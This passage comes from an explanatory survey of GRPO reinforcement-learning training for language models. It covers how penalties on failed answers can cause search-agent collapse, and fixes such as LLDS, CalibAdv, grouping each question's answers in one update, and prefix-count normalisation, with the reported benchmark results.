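The experiments give some reason to keep the penalties and to choose carefully which ones to reduce. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.14 with plain GRPO, 40.00 when Deng and colleagues applied NTHR's reduction to every token in the failed answers, and 39.84 when they removed all penalties. These gaps are small, and the comparison covers only one model.

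### Collapse in search agents

The problem is more serious when a model works in several rounds. A search agent writes a query, reads the documents a search engine returns, and then searches again or answers. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom also developed NTHR, studied why GRPO training of such agents often ends with the model writing nonsense.

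Deng and colleagues found that the collapse begins well before the reward falls. In one run, the probability of correct answers first stayed flat, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training failed. They call this a death spiral. As the model becomes less sure of its answers, the prediction errors in failed answers grow, which strengthens the penalties on those answers and further reduces the model's confidence.

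Many of the penalized steps were good. By about training step 140, around 60% of the failed answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. In one example, two answers about the winner of the 2015 NRL grand final, an Australian rugby league match, used nearly identical queries. One ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" and succeeded. The other ended with "North Queensland" and failed, so GRPO penalized its whole search too.

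The proposed remedy, LLDS, leaves these penalties in place and protects the successful answers instead. When an update lowers the probability of a search step or final answer in a response with a non-negative advantage, LLDS adds a loss on only the tokens whose probability fell. It is similar to DPO-Positive, but it works on each step separately, so a gain in one step can't cancel out a drop in another.

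Training with LLDS remained stable in all four Qwen2.5 models tested. The average share of exact matches on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% with GRPO to 48.0% with LLDS for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gains include the benefit of training for longer as well as that of protecting correct steps.

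In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested LLDS separately and compared it with their own method, CalibAdv. They counted an intermediate step as probably correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a successful answer's searches. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalized steps in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct.

CalibAdv reduces the penalty on a step in proportion to the share of its documents that also appear in successful attempts. If two of three documents match, a third of the penalty remains. It also increases the rewards on final answers to balance the penalties, and moves the marker that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, where training doesn't affect it. The table shows average word overlap with the reference answers.

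| Model | GRPO | LLDS | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | 54.70 | 56.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.75 | 49.52 | 51.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | No usable checkpoint | 52.26 |

LLDS again prevented collapse in two models, with smaller gains than in the original study, but failed on the third. CalibAdv worked on all three models, but it changes three things at once, so these totals don't show how much of the benefit comes from softer penalties on correct searches.

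### Whether opposing pushes already sort the tokens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that conflicts between successful and failed answers are useful. They measured every token's log-probability before and after GRPO updates and found that nearly half of the tokens moved against their own answer's advantage, with many tokens in failed answers becoming more likely and many in successful answers becoming less likely. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on successful answers alone.

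Cheng and colleagues attribute this to copies of the same token affecting each other, mainly when the model was unsure of the token in both places. The upward and downward pushes cancel for tokens that are equally common in successful and failed answers, while tokens more typical of successful answers are still pushed up overall. *DaGRPO* (2025) describes the same cancellation as a conflict that weakens training, whereas Cheng and colleagues see it as a filter that turns a reward for the whole answer into rough credit for individual tokens.

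To test this, they had the model complete answers many times with and without a given token. In both correct and failed answers, tokens that had gained probability led to success more often than tokens that had lost it. The difference shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the answers were correct or nearly all were wrong. The filter is therefore least reliable when a lone failed answer is heavily penalized.

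Training without penalties mostly raised the probability of formatting and stock phrases. When correct answers gain less probability under GRPO, some of the difference may therefore have little to do with reasoning, so the small gains seen in LLD aren't necessarily a sign of damage.

The filter works only if the answers to a question are in the same update, but standard software often splits them at random across several updates. Cheng and colleagues kept each question's answers together and, in a further run, also balanced the numbers of correct and failed answers. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

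| Model | GRPO | Groups kept together | Kept together and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.0 |

The largest model's gain is inflated because its baseline collapsed during training. Keeping groups together is still an attractive first step because it needs no token scores or extra model.

Other methods look for the error directly, as Step-DPO does. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a reward model that scores each step to find the first mistake in a failed answer, then gives extra credit, or at least no penalty, to the steps before it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples several continuations from the same partial answer and masks the shared part, so the loss for those continuations covers only the text after it.

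### Fresh samples and steps that become rare

With a fixed dataset, DPO penalizes the quotation in the Donne pair on every pass. *What Broke & Why* stresses that GRPO instead needs answers from the current model. Across eight new answers to the same question, the model may give the quotation after the right title in some and after the wrong one in others. The updates to the quotation's probability would then partly offset each other.

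Fresh sampling also helps when a useful step happens to appear only in a group's failed answers. If the step leads to success more often than the alternatives, later groups will tend to reward it. Rare successes get extra weight, since the only right answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65. LLD still occurs with freshly sampled answers, but later samples give the model a chance to recover.

That chance depends on how often the model still produces the step. If a step appears in 30% of answers, a group of eight answers has a 94% chance of including it at least once. At 5%, the chance is 34%, and at 0.1% it is less than 1%. An answer containing the step must also succeed to earn a reward. Once the step has almost disappeared, GRPO no longer penalizes it directly but also has almost no opportunity to reward it.

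Sullivan and Koller produced this failure in a toy task. GPT-2 small had to make four left-or-right choices, and one of the 16 possible paths had the top reward of 1. In one version, every other path with the same first choice had a reward of −1, and all paths with the opposite first choice had a reward of 0.7. The model found the best path early in training, but most of its answers with the same first choice got −1, so GRPO made that choice less likely. In all five runs, the model never took the best path in the last 50 of 250 steps.

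Sullivan and Koller's fix divides each token's term by the number of answers that share the text up to and including that token. Training still pushes down the shared first choice when its average reward is low, but the push is smaller relative to the reward for the later choices that set the best path apart. With this change, the model took the best path 75% of the time at the end of training, although one of the five runs still lost that path completely.
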